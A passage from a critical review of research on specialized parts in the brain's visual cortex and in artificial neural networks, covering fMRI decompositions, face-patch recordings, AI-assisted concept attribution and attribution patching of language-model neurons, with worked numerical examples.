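They also compared 30 of the dimensions with 52 ordinary categories, such as birds and vehicles. In high-level visual areas, the two sets typically explained the same 19% of the variation in responses. The dimensions alone explained another 10%, and the categories alone another 2%.

The dimensions clearly did better than the categories, but the comparison was slightly uneven because category labels were all or nothing, while every image had its own value on each dimension. The dimensions could therefore capture how much of a head is visible, which would also affect a face module's response. They also explained an extra 8% in early visual areas, where few would expect categories to matter, so some of their advantage probably comes from simple features such as color and texture.

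Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, used the same scans to examine a face-selective region. When they plotted its average response to nine kinds of face and nine kinds of object, the response to faces was much stronger. When they ranked all 720 kinds of object by response, the response declined smoothly, and the top ten included animals and body parts. They think faces and objects appear separate because experimenters sample only the two ends of a continuous range. They may be right, but most animals have faces, and photographs differ in how much of a face they show, so even a pure face detector would give graded responses to these images.

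### Splitting an area into components

Van Dyck and colleagues wanted to find out what a face area, a body area and a scene area respond to without choosing the categories or dimensions beforehand. They used data from the four people who had completed every session of the Natural Scenes Dataset, the source of the food component. Each had seen 10,000 photographs three times in a 7-tesla scanner, and 1,000 of the photographs were the same for everyone. A separate localizer located the three areas in each person.

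They then decomposed each area on its own with non-negative matrix factorization, the method Khosla and colleagues had applied to the whole ventral visual pathway. It starts from a table *X* with a row for every image and a column for every voxel, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

*X* ≈ *WH*.

Each column of *W* lists how strongly one component responds to every image. The matching row of *H* lists how much that component contributes to every voxel. No number in *W* or *H* may be negative.

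For example, a face component might contribute to three voxels with weights of 3, 2 and 0, and a body component with weights of 0, 1 and 2.

| Image | Face component | Body component | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Dancer from behind | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Dancer facing the camera | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The scanner supplies only the last three columns, and the method works out the weights and the other two columns. Voxel 2 belongs to both components, which couldn't happen if each voxel had to go into a single cluster. Since nothing is negative, components can only add to one another. A method that allowed subtraction might return "faces minus bodies", which is harder to interpret as a part of anything. Scanner data do contain negative numbers, because researchers express responses relative to an average, so van Dyck and colleagues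 first added the same amount to every response in an area.

Van Dyck and colleagues still had to choose how many components to look for. Too few would merge distinct patterns, and too many would fit noise. They tried numbers from 1 to 100 in steps of three and tested how well each number of components predicted data they had held back. To do this, they divided the table by images and by voxels into four blocks. They fitted components to one block, used two others to work out how the remaining images and voxels relate to those components, and predicted the fourth.

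The smallest case has two images, two voxels and one component. If image 2 produces a response of 4 in voxel 1 and 6 in voxel 2, and image 1 produces 3 in voxel 2, then image 1 is half as effective and should produce 2 in voxel 1. The researchers chose the size with the smallest error for each area in each person.

The factorization can give different results from different starting points, so the researchers ran it 100 times per area and kept the patterns that recurred. They then matched components across the four people by their responses to the shared photographs, and kept those with an average correlation above 0.3. This left eight components in the face area, 10 in the scene area and 20 in the body area, which together explained 33%, 29% and 39% of the variation in the voxels' responses in those areas. Each area also had a larger set of components that differed more from person to person.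 A different cutoff or set of photographs would change the number of shared components, so these counts shouldn't be taken as the number of parts in each area.

To name the components, 38 volunteers looked at the 20 images that activated each one most and suggested short labels for what the images had in common. The researchers checked the labels with CLIP, a neural network trained to match images with text. They used it to score how well each label matched all the photographs used for fitting, giving more weight to those that activated the component strongly. They then subtracted each label's average score across components, so that vague labels that suit everything would not be chosen. All but two components got a label. Van Dyck and colleagues treat these labels as hypotheses, which seems wise given how hard it has been to establish that the food component responds to food.

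### What the areas contain

The most consistent components in each area related to its preferred category and often distinguished parts or types within it. The body area had separate components for whole bodies, arms, hands and faces. Components in the scene area distinguished indoor from outdoor, enclosed from open and urban from natural scenes. The face area had no separate components for eyes, noses and mouths, perhaps because the faces in these photographs are small. Most components formed their own clusters of voxels within the area. This is good evidence for hidden specialization, because a standard localizer would have shown each area as a single uniform region.

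The same three areas also had components for things outside their specialty, so none of them looks like a clean module. The face area had components for animals, food and text; the body area for food, vehicles and indoor scenes; and the scene area for food and people. Even the most face-selective voxels also responded to bodies and animals, the most body-selective to actions, faces and elongated objects, and the most scene-selective to vehicles, furniture and people. Weakly selective voxels included by the localizer therefore don't fully explain the mixed responses.

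This is hard to interpret, though, because in everyday photographs bodies and animals usually appear with faces, vehicles with streets, and skis with the people wearing them. Unless the factorization separates such pairs perfectly, an area that responds only to faces will seem to respond to bodies as well. The text component in the face area is harder to explain this way, but it continued into the neighboring area for written words, so it may come from voxels near the boundary.

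Van Dyck and colleagues then used each area's components to predict responses across the cortex to new photographs. Components from one area helped to predict activity in the others. Food components were spread across several areas, which largely fits the dimensional account. A face component from the body area reappeared in face areas as far away as the prefrontal cortex. They count this as evidence for distributed maps too, but separate face modules that work together would give the same result.

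The study allowed for three possible outcomes: a few components confined to an area and its preferred category, a common set that did not depend on the area, or a mixture. The results make both extremes unlikely, at least at the scale of voxels. But nearly everything between them counts as a mixture, so the results don't show how close the cortex is to either one.

### Mixed voxels and smooth hills

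A defender of category-selective areas can reply that voxels are too coarse to show how individual neurons are tuned. As in the earlier example with two voxels, a mix of neurons that respond only to faces and neurons that respond only to food would look like tissue tuned to both. Van Dyck and colleagues accept that tuning may be more discrete at finer scales. The near-total face selectivity recorded in one macaque face patch in 2006 gives the reply some support. So does *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020), which found that every visually responsive site in two monkeys' face patches preferred faces to all the other categories shown.

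However, mixing within voxels cannot explain graded responses in single cells. For *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues recorded from cells in and around macaque face patches while showing the monkeys hundreds of objects. The cells responded to some objects more than others, and the researchers could predict how strongly a cell preferred faces from its responses to objects alone. Color and simple shape did not account for this link.

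Khosla and Wehbe found something similar in models of human brain areas. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, they trained networks to predict an area's responses but left out all pictures of its preferred category. The networks' units still mostly preferred that category when later shown pictures of it. A face area may therefore detect features that other things also have, but to a lesser degree than faces.

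A supporter of the dimensional account would add that a cluster may be the peak of a smooth map. A localizer would draw a boundary around such a peak even though the map has no edge there.

In *Heterogeneous Redistribution of Facial Subcategory Information Within and Outside the Face-Selective Domain* (2018), Miyakawa, Majima and colleagues recorded from grids of electrodes in the temporal cortex of two macaques and found both clustered and more widely distributed activity in the same tissue. Activity that distinguished faces from other things formed a cluster that stayed in about the same place throughout the response. Activity that distinguished a face's species, viewpoint or identity was spread more widely, including outside the cluster. Summing signals over several millimeters made it easier to tell faces from other things but harder to make the finer distinctions. Since fMRI voxels also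 sum signals, fMRI probably makes the cortex look more devoted to broad categories than it is and hides finer specialization.

### Telling a border from a slope

Blur in a measurement makes a sharp border look gradual. If a face area has a perfectly sharp border and the instrument spreads each signal in a bell shape with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the measured response will take about 2.6 mm to rise from 10% to 90% of its maximum. With a blur of 0.1 mm, it will take only about 0.26 mm. If the real transition were 2.6 mm wide, it would measure about 3.6 mm with the larger blur and still 2.6 mm with the smaller one. Researchers can therefore distinguish a sharp border from a gradual one by checking whether the transition keeps narrowing as resolution improves. fMRI is of limited use for this, because blood vessels spread its signal however small the voxels are.

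Electrodes can measure how face selectivity changes across the cortex if researchers know exactly where the tips are. In *Neurophysiological Organization of the Middle Face Patch in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Aparicio, Issa and DiCarlo (2016) used x-rays to locate 990 recording sites in and around this patch in two monkeys. Near the center, as many as 93% of sites responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to objects, and this share fell gradually in every direction. About a quarter of the sites inside the patch had a d′ (a measure of how well responses separate faces from objects) above 2, and none of those well outside did.

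Modeling the patch as a hard-edged disk fit the data about as well as modeling it as a smooth hill. Both models explained only about a third of the variation, largely because neighboring sites differed so much. Sites less than half a millimeter apart on the same electrode track differed in d′ by about 1.0 on average in one monkey and 0.75 in the other, far more than noise or the choice of images could explain.

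These data rule out a patch made entirely of face cells, but they are less convincing evidence that the patch lacks a sharp edge. Aparicio and colleagues grouped sites by their distance from the center, and a patch with a sharp but ragged outline would also appear to fade gradually in this analysis. Most recordings also combined signals from several neurons, although a smaller set of single neurons from one monkey showed the same decline.

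A better experiment would record single neurons every tenth of a millimeter or so along straight lines across the edge of a patch, while the animal views hundreds of kinds of image. Researchers would need to analyze each neuron separately. If the average response to faces falls from 10 to 7, specialized cells may be thinning out, with 30% of the neurons no longer responding to faces, or each cell's tuning may be changing, with all of them responding a little less. If the edge is gradual, the number of areas would be a poor measure of how specialized the cortex is, even though the cells at the center would be just as specialized.

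Anatomy could provide an independent check. In *Inferotemporal face patches are histo-architectonically distinct*, Oishi, Berezovskii and colleagues (2024) scanned two macaques and later stained their brain tissue for an enzyme that reflects how much energy cells use. The middle lateral face patch, roughly the one Aparicio and colleagues mapped, stained more darkly than two other face patches. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for gradual changes in staining across the surrounding cortex. They compared average staining and did not trace edges, so the patch could still fade into its surroundings. An abrupt change in both staining and single-neuron selectivity at the same place would be strong evidence for a border, because smooth maps give no reason to expect an abrupt change in either.

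## Whether image and text attribution finds new specialized parts in the brain

Van Dyck and colleagues had 38 volunteers label the components of three areas. Labeling the whole visual cortex that way would take far too long, so other researchers use AI models that can describe pictures. Their method, called image attribution, comes from work on artificial networks. To learn what a component responds to, they collect the images that drive it most strongly and work out what those images share. Researchers do the same with text.

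A search like this may find a region that nobody knew about, a new component within a known area, or only a new description of a known area, for instance that part of the body area prefers hands. These three results can look much the same on a colored map of the brain.

### From photographs to concepts

*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky et al., 2025) automated the whole procedure. It analyzed 19 known visual regions separately, using scans of all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, which was also the source of the food component. Around 10,000 photographs per person is not many for learning thousands of components, so it also used an encoding model to predict each person's responses to about 120,000 photographs that nobody had seen in the scanner.

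Wasserman and colleagues decomposed the responses within each region, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and three older methods. For each component, they took the six photographs with the highest measured activation and the ten with the highest predicted activation. One AI model wrote a detailed caption for each photograph, and another read the 16 captions and proposed things that at least half of the photographs might share. They split the work this way because models that looked at many pictures at once often gave wrong or overly general answers.

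Describing every component this way would have cost too much, so the researchers described only the most promising ones, more than 10,000 in all, and merged near-duplicates into a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts. An AI model then checked which concepts each photograph showed, and a second, stricter check had to confirm each concept it found. With these labels, a computer can score any component against any concept.

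The score starts from the 0.2% of photographs that activate a component most. The researchers counted what fraction of them show the concept, multiplied the fraction by up to 2 if the concept is rare in the whole collection, and averaged the results for measured and predicted responses. They did this on half of the photographs, having used the other half to choose the best component for each concept. That leaves about 5,000 photographs with measured responses and 60,000 with predicted ones, so the top 0.2% comes to 10 and 120 photographs. Suppose surfing appears in 3 of the 10 and in 48 of the 120, and is rare enough to earn the full factor of 2. The score is

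(2 × 3/10 + 2 × 48/120) / 2 = (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7.

Wasserman and colleagues counted a concept as matched if a component scored above 0.5, and also reported a stricter threshold of 0.8. The lower threshold is lenient, since a rare concept can pass when just over a quarter of the top photographs show it.

Scoring on separate photographs helps rule out chance matches, but not errors caused by things that appear together in both halves of the collection. Surfers nearly always appear with waves, so a component that responds to waves would look like a surfing component in either half.

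### How many concepts found a match

The table gives the average number of matched concepts per person. Independent component analysis (ICA), one of the older methods, looks for patterns that vary independently of one another.

| Method | Measured only, above 0.5 | Measured only, above 0.8 | Predicted added, above 0.5 | Predicted added, above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 4 | 86 | 15 |
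| ICA | 11 | 2 | 207 | 34 |
| SAE | 104 | 18 | 219 | 51 |
| SAE and ICA together | 105 | 18 | 250 | 58 |

Most concepts in the dictionary had no good match. SAEs matched about 8% of them with measured responses alone, and the best combination with predicted responses matched 19%. A missing match is weak evidence that the brain has no component for that concept, because the dictionary includes concepts, such as "wicker basket", that few photographs show.

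The number of matches is also a poor count of specialized parts. The labels for one photograph of a surfer include "surfer", "surfboard", "surfing", "waves", "rolling waves" and "water activities", and a single component that responds to such photographs could match all of them. The number of components is a poor count too, because many components can share one description. In one participant, a single SAE produced 8,858 components that scored above 0.5, even after the researchers removed near-duplicates. These matched only about a sixth of the concepts, so dozens of components must share a typical description. When Wasserman and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on measured responses alone, it produced nearly twice as many such components, even though SAEs trained that way matched fewer concepts.

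SAE components may do better than single voxels because they separate populations of neurons that share a voxel, as Kanwisher's group would expect. But they may also do better just because each component pools many voxels with similar preferences, which reduces noise. SAEs had about 2.5 times as many matches as voxels both before and after adding predicted responses, which have no scanner noise. Noise is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though half of each score still came from measured responses.

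Penalizing the SAE for using many components at once increased the share of concepts it matched more than adding components did. In one participant, the smallest SAE matched 12% of concepts without the penalty and 22% with the strongest penalty. An SAE eight times larger matched only 18% without the penalty. This fits the idea that any one scene engages few of the brain's parts. But a component that is active for few photographs is also easier to describe in a word or two, whether or not the brain uses it.

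In the body area on the side of the brain, Wasserman and colleagues found components for surfing, soccer, tennis, jumping, tooth brushing, hands and neckwear. In a scene area, they found separate components for landscapes, commercial buildings and stone architecture. If these components hold up, they are new parts of known areas. The researchers could not have found a new region because they fixed the borders of all 19 regions beforehand.

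### Do different people have the same components?

Wasserman and colleagues compared the concepts they had matched to the same brain region in different people. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of concepts on every person's list by the number on at least one person's list. If one person's list is hands, jumping, tennis and surfing, and another's is hands, jumping, tennis and neckwear, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.

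| Region | Pairs of people | Groups of four | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrastriate body area | 0.84* | 0.72* | 0.61* |
| Fusiform body area | 0.76 | 0.60* | 0.48* |
| Fusiform face area | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.42* |
| Occipital face area | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Parahippocampal place area | 0.75 | 0.58* | 0.44* |
| Occipital place area | 0.80* | 0.66* | 0.55* |
| Retrosplenial cortex (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
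| Visual word form area | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Occipital word form area | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.38* |

Fifteen of these 27 figures are not significant, even though they look high. The researchers compared each figure with the result of assigning regions to people at random, so that one person's face area might be compared with another's scene area. The face area's overlap of 0.73 for pairs was not clearly higher than the overlap between mismatched regions. Much of the agreement must come from concepts that turn up in most of the visual cortex.

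There is good evidence that the extrastriate body area and the occipital place area each have their own set of concepts. The evidence is weak for the face and word areas, and for two of them it never reached significance. Concepts that spread over many regions would fit the dimensional account, though here too the cause may be that some things appear together in photographs.

### What predicted responses add

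An encoding model usually starts from the features of a network trained on huge numbers of pictures. If that network separates tennis photographs from soccer photographs, the predicted responses may separate the two sports more cleanly than the brain's own responses do. Adding predicted responses doubled the number of concepts SAEs matched and raised the number ICA matched nearly twentyfold, so it matters whether these matches come from the brain or from the model.

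In one participant, Wasserman and colleagues trained every method on measured and predicted responses together, then scored the components against measured responses only. ICA matched 10% of concepts, compared with less than 1% when trained on measured responses alone, so the predictions did help it find patterns that also appear in real scans. SAEs gained much less, going from 6.2% to 8.2%. The score for single voxels, which need no training, differed by almost one percentage point between the same two analyses, so the SAEs' small gain is little evidence that the predictions helped them.

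The score depends heavily on predicted responses. SAEs and ICA together matched 21.5% of concepts when the researchers included these responses in the scoring, but only 9.8% when they left them out. Some of the difference is legitimate, because a larger collection contains better examples and predictions are free of noise. The rest could be structure that the encoding model introduced, and we can't separate the two from these results.

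The encoding model could also make people look more alike than they are. Its developers trained it on all eight participants together, so a preference learned from one person's scans may influence its predictions for another. The matches with measured responses alone are therefore the safest estimate of what the brain data contain.

### Pictures and stories made to order

Researchers can also generate the ideal picture instead of searching for it. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (Luo, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) introduced BrainDiVE, which combines an encoding model with an image generator. The generator turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, BrainDiVE uses the encoding model to adjust the picture in a way that raises the predicted activity of the chosen voxels. The researchers made pictures for voxels that prefer faces, places, words, bodies or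 food and compared them with the photographs that had activated the same voxels most.

A related method, BrainSCUBA, produces a caption for each voxel. It represents each picture as a vector of numbers, **e**, and predicts the voxel's response by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results (**w** · **e**). Among vectors of the same length, the one that points in the same direction as **w** gives the highest predicted response. That vector may not correspond to any real picture, so BrainSCUBA blends the vectors of real photographs closest to it, and a captioning model turns the blend into words.

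Both methods have trouble with a voxel that contains two populations of neurons. Suppose faces have the list (1, 0) and food has (0, 1), and half the neurons in a voxel respond to each, so its weights are (1, 1). A face or a plate of food alone produces a response of 1, while a picture halfway between, (0.71, 0.71), produces 1.41. The ideal picture might show a person eating, and a researcher might conclude that the voxel is specialized for meals, although none of its neurons are. A decomposition that separates the populations first would avoid this mistake.

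The results so far are mostly new descriptions of known areas. *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (Luo, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) traced responses to particular parts of a photograph and found that the preferences of the higher visual cortex divide broadly into people, scenes and food. Hwang, Adeli and colleagues (2025) extended the search for each region's preferred images to the whole brain. Their method also relies on an encoding model, so the preferences it suggests are hypotheses to be tested in a scanner.

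Language researchers have since run such tests. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024), they derived short explanations of what 500 voxels in each of three people respond to. They kept the 40 voxels per person with the most stable explanations and chose 17 of these by hand for variety. GPT-4 then wrote stories with one paragraph for each voxel, such as a paragraph about food for a voxel thought to prefer food. In new scans, the researchers compared each voxel's response to its own paragraph with its responses to the others. The method explained both single voxels and larger regions.

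This is a much better test than scoring old scans, because the researchers settled on an explanation before collecting the data. But they tested only 17 of the 500 voxels, chosen from those most likely to work, so the results are weak evidence about the typical voxel. A paragraph about food may also differ from the others in mood or vocabulary, and the comparison would not rule out either as the real cause.

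### Borrowing the parts from a network

Wasserman and colleagues decomposed the brain's responses, while other researchers decompose a network's features and then look for voxels that match the resulting parts. These parts are easier to interpret, but they are parts of the network, and a good match shows only that the brain's responses vary in a similar way.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained SAEs on six vision networks and matched each voxel with the most similar SAE component. Components that matched the face area responded to faces, and those that matched a food-selective region responded to food. The highest similarity for any voxel was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. The average across voxels was only 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in a voxel's responses, though scanner noise lowers this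 figure.

Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026), in *Prototypes of the Mind*, rewrote a network's description of each photograph as a mixture of 1,000 visual patterns, which they call prototypes. A weighted sum of prototypes predicted brain responses better than the network's original features did, with an average correlation of 0.39 instead of 0.34. The prototypes with the largest weights in face, body and scene areas showed faces, bodies and scenes. *Bridging Brains and Concepts* used 214 yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows a person, and its maps also agreed with the familiar areas. Both results are useful checks on the methods, but they concern areas that were already known.

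*Disentangling Superpositions* (Zeng and Gallant, 2025) bears more directly on hidden specialization. Encoding models for language usually describe each word with a list of numbers, and these lists store more concepts than they have numbers, another case of superposition. The paper explains that different combinations of concepts can then lead to identical predictions, so a voxel's weights do not reveal what it prefers.

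A small example shows how this could hide a specialized voxel. Suppose a model represents each of three concepts with two numbers: (1, 0) for time, (0, 1) for space and (0.71, 0.71) for number. A voxel responds only to number. If the concepts appear separately and equally often, the best-fitting weights are about (0.35, 0.35).

| | Time | Space | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel's real response | 0 | 0 | 1 |
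| Model's prediction | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The specialized voxel looks unspecialized, and a voxel that actually responded at 0.35, 0.35 and 0.5 would get the same weights. A model with a separate entry for each concept could distinguish the two voxels. Zeng and Gallant therefore convert the dense lists into much longer ones in which each entry stands for one concept and most entries are zero. They used the longer lists to separate overlapping maps of time, space and number in the brain.

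The new model predicts brain responses about as well as the dense models, according to the Gallant Lab's summary (2025). Prediction alone therefore gives no reason to prefer its account of the voxels, and the separated maps are best treated as a clearer description of tissue that researchers had already mapped.

### Taking the concept out of the picture

If a component responds to photographs of surfing, researchers can test whether it responds to the surfing itself by removing the surfing and leaving everything else. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) did this for 260 concepts in *From Activation to Specificity*. An image generator made pictures of each concept, and an editing model removed the concept from some of them, for example by replacing the writing on signs with shapes or paint. The researchers also generated pictures of related things, such as a beach or a wave for surfing,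 and used an encoding model to predict the response to every picture.

They then subtracted the response to the strongest rival pictures from the response to the concept. If a voxel responds at 2.0 to surfing and at 2.3 to the related pictures that activate it most, its specificity is −0.3. A search for strong responses would include this voxel in a surfing region, but the comparison excludes it.

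When Golbari and colleagues selected voxels by the strength of their response, as an earlier method does, 73.4% of the supposed regions in one participant failed the comparison. When they selected voxels by specificity and dropped concepts that failed on a first set of pictures, 23% failed on a second set. The text region passed, but a surfing region reported by the earlier method failed and probably responds to water, people or posture. This is a reason to be careful with the surfing component in *BrainExplore* too, although it came from a different method.

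Both percentages come from predicted responses to generated pictures, and the problem looks less severe in real scans. For the 50 best concepts, regions selected by response strength had an average specificity of −0.44 on generated pictures but 0.27 on real photographs with measured responses. The photographs may have been an easier test, because the dataset contains few of the most confusing alternatives.

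In the measured data, specificity was significant in 47 of 260 tests, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Many of the other tests had too few suitable photographs to be fair. Among the better-supported results, pictures of faces, hands and legs activate different parts of the face and body areas, and handwriting, signs and logos produce distinct patterns around the word areas. These results again describe known areas in finer detail.

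### An animal region and a landscape region?

The boldest claim to have found new regions comes from AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They took an AI model that handles video, sound and text, and arranged its units on a flat sheet. They then trained it further so that units close together on the sheet would respond alike. For pairs of units in the same neighborhood, they compared the correlation *r* between the units' responses with the units' closeness *d*, and minimized

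loss = ½ (1 − corr(*r*, *d*)).

The loss is 0 when similarity follows closeness perfectly and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. Topo-Omni, the model trained with this loss, developed clusters of units for faces, scenes, speech and other categories without any brain data. A version trained without the loss had about as many selective units, with preferences about as strong, but those units were scattered over the sheet.

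AlKhamissi and colleagues then looked for clusters that nobody had described in people. They cut 49 short films into two-second segments and grouped the segments by content, using Topo-Omni's activity to decide when to stop dividing a group. In existing scans of 83 people who had watched the films, they compared the response to each group with the response to all the others. Segments showing faces activated part of the underside of the brain, though not quite where the usual face area lies. Segments showing animals and segments showing natural landscapes each activated a network in the prefrontal cortex, mostly on the right. The researchers know of no earlier report of either network.

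However, all 135 animal segments came from one film, a nature documentary, and all 105 landscape segments came from a film about mountain biking, so each comparison is between one film and the rest. The films presumably also differed in music, pace, camera work and suspense, any of which might affect the prefrontal cortex. With 83 people, even a small effect from these differences could be statistically significant.

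The model also contributed less than it may appear. AlKhamissi and colleagues used Topo-Omni to choose which segments to compare, but its sheet has no prefrontal cortex, so it could not predict where in the brain the difference would be. The published maps show only the top 10% of the significant points, which makes the responses look more compact than they were. The researchers acknowledge that they used a single dataset and that nobody has disrupted these areas to see what happens. They found two candidate regions in old scans, and no new experiment has confirmed either.

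### A test that could fail

To confirm one of these discoveries, researchers would need to scan new people as they view new pictures chosen to separate the proposed description from the alternatives. For example, *BrainExplore*'s component for tooth brushing might instead respond to any hand near a mouth, or to bathrooms.

| Picture | If it prefers tooth brushing | If it prefers hands near mouths | If it prefers bathrooms |
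|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth in a bathroom | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Brushing teeth on a beach | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Playing a harmonica on a beach | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Cleaning a bathroom floor | Weak | Weak | Strong |

Ordinary photographs are mostly like the first row, which is useless for choosing between the descriptions. The other rows separate them.

The researchers would first have to locate the component in each new person with some of the original images, as Fang and colleagues did for food. They should then fix its weight in each voxel and publish the expected order of responses before they collect the rest of the data. Otherwise they could always find some description that fits the results.

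Even a study of six people could be convincing. If the component had no preference between brushing teeth and playing a harmonica on the beach, each person would have a one-in-two chance of responding more strongly to brushing teeth, and all six would do so only once in 64 times. A laboratory that tested 20 such components in each study would still expect about one false success every three studies, so it should state in advance how many it will test.

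Researchers could test the animal region by marking its borders from the existing scans and showing new people clips of many species from many films, along with equally gripping clips without animals. A region for animals should respond to a dull film about cows and not to a car chase. If the tooth-brushing component turns out not to be specific to tooth-brushing, the most likely reason is that it responds strongly to the harmonica. The component would then be real and reproducible but mislabeled.

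## Whether neural networks develop specialized parts without being built to

Artificial networks are easier to record and alter than brains, and they can also help explain why specialized parts exist. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, much of it on active neurons, so the brain's tasks might be on separate neurons only because this saves energy. An ordinary artificial network has no penalty for active units. If training still produces specialized parts, saving energy can't be the only reason for them.

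### Branches, clusters and faces

An early example arose by accident in AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its designers split the first layers into two branches so that the network could run on two graphics processors. After training, one branch mostly detected black-and-white edges and the other mostly detected colors. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports the same division in retrained copies of AlexNet, in other networks with split early layers, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

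In one layer of a later network, InceptionV1, all 30 features related to curves sit in a single branch, which contains only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The odds of that happening by chance are less than one in 10²⁰. The branch also takes input from larger patches of the image than the neighboring branches do, which may help it detect curves. But the matching branch in the previous layer specializes in color, so patch size is probably not the whole explanation.

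These branches were designed into the network, although what each one detects was not. Voss and colleagues found a weaker version of the same division in networks without branches, where color detectors in the first layer tend to connect to different second-layer neurons than edge detectors do. Daniel Filan and colleagues reported in 2021 that trained networks generally split into densely connected clusters more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. However, identifying clusters of connections doesn't reveal what each cluster does.

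The neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes wrote in a published comment on *Branch Specialization* that many of their colleagues would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental instructions. Results from the networks suggest that separating two pathways early might be enough.

In the best-known result on vision, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022, *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*) found that networks trained to recognize objects were poor at recognizing faces, and vice versa. When they trained one network on both tasks, it developed largely separate systems for the two. Other categories separated to varying degrees. In a talk, Dobs reported less separation for food and cars, which she described as categories without apparent specialization in the brain. However, Khosla and colleagues found a food component in the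 brain, which makes the match between networks and brains less clear. *A tale of two lexica* proposes that the demands of different tasks may also explain why the brain has two separate areas for storing words.

A preference for faces is much weaker evidence of specialization than separate systems are. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Song, Baek and colleagues shuffled AlexNet's weights at random and showed the network faces and 15 other kinds of image. Some units in its last convolutional layer still preferred faces, although the network could no longer do anything useful with faces.

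### Describing a network's parts in words

Dobs and colleagues chose the tasks in advance, but text attribution lets researchers describe a part of a network without doing so. CLIP suits this method because it turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that researchers can compare directly. In many versions of CLIP, the list for a picture is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network, including its attention heads.

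In 2023 Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt used this to label the heads. They recorded what each head contributed to many pictures, then searched a large collection of phrases for the few that best accounted for how its contribution varied. If a head's contribution is close to the list for "red" when the picture shows a tomato or a fire engine, close to the list for "green" when it shows a lawn, and does not vary with shape, the search would return color words. Some heads did follow color and others followed shape, number or place, but many had no clear role.

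They also tested some of the labels by removing heads. CLIP tends to mistake a land bird for a water bird when there is water behind it. Removing the heads labeled as representing places made this mistake less common, so those labels described something the network used.

Single neurons were harder to label. In a 2024 follow-up, Gandelsman and colleagues traced how each neuron affects CLIP's output through later attention heads. A typical neuron had a noticeable effect on fewer than 2% of pictures, but the phrases that described its effect often named unrelated things, such as ships and cars. A neuron can evidently have little effect on most pictures without being specialized, as one would expect from superposition.

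### Finding the neurons behind a task

In August 2026 Han and colleagues asked whether language models divide their work as the human brain does. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They matched each domain to a brain network and tested six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

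Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, which changes the right answer. "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". In a physical pair, the object is either charcoal or a steel knife, and the model must predict whether it absorbs or reflects light. In a social pair, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model must predict how he feels.

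The direct way to find out which neurons matter is to replace one neuron's activity with its value from the other prompt, run the model and see how the answer changes. Each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million of the neurons Han and colleagues studied, so this would take millions of runs for every pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the answer is to every neuron. A neuron's score is

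attribution = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of change in the neuron's activity. Three hypothetical neurons show why both factors matter.

| Neuron | Activity for "keys" | Activity for "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
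| C | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 |

Of the three neurons, only A both detects plurals and influences the verb. Neuron B detects plurals better than A does but has almost no influence on the verb, while neuron C influences the verb but carries no information about whether there is one key or several.

The estimate assumes that a neuron's effect changes linearly with its activity, so it can be badly wrong when the effect levels off. Suppose A's influence on the verb stops growing once its activity passes 2. At an activity of 3, the gradient is then 0, and so is the score. Yet replacing 3 with 0.5 would lower the preference for "are" by 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses a refined version, which averages the gradient over points between the two prompts. Here the average is 0.24, and multiplying it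 by the difference of 2.5 gives the correct 0.6.

Han and colleagues used the simpler version of attribution patching, then checked the neurons it selected by replacing their activity. This check can reveal neurons that were wrongly selected, but not those that attribution patching missed.

### How much the tasks share

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons kept for both tasks divided by the number kept for at least one. The index averaged 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

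These percentages are easy to misread, because the index is lower than the share of one list that reappears in the other. If two lists of 1,000 neurons have *s* in common, then

J = *s* / (2,000 − *s*), so *s* = 2,000J / (1 + J).

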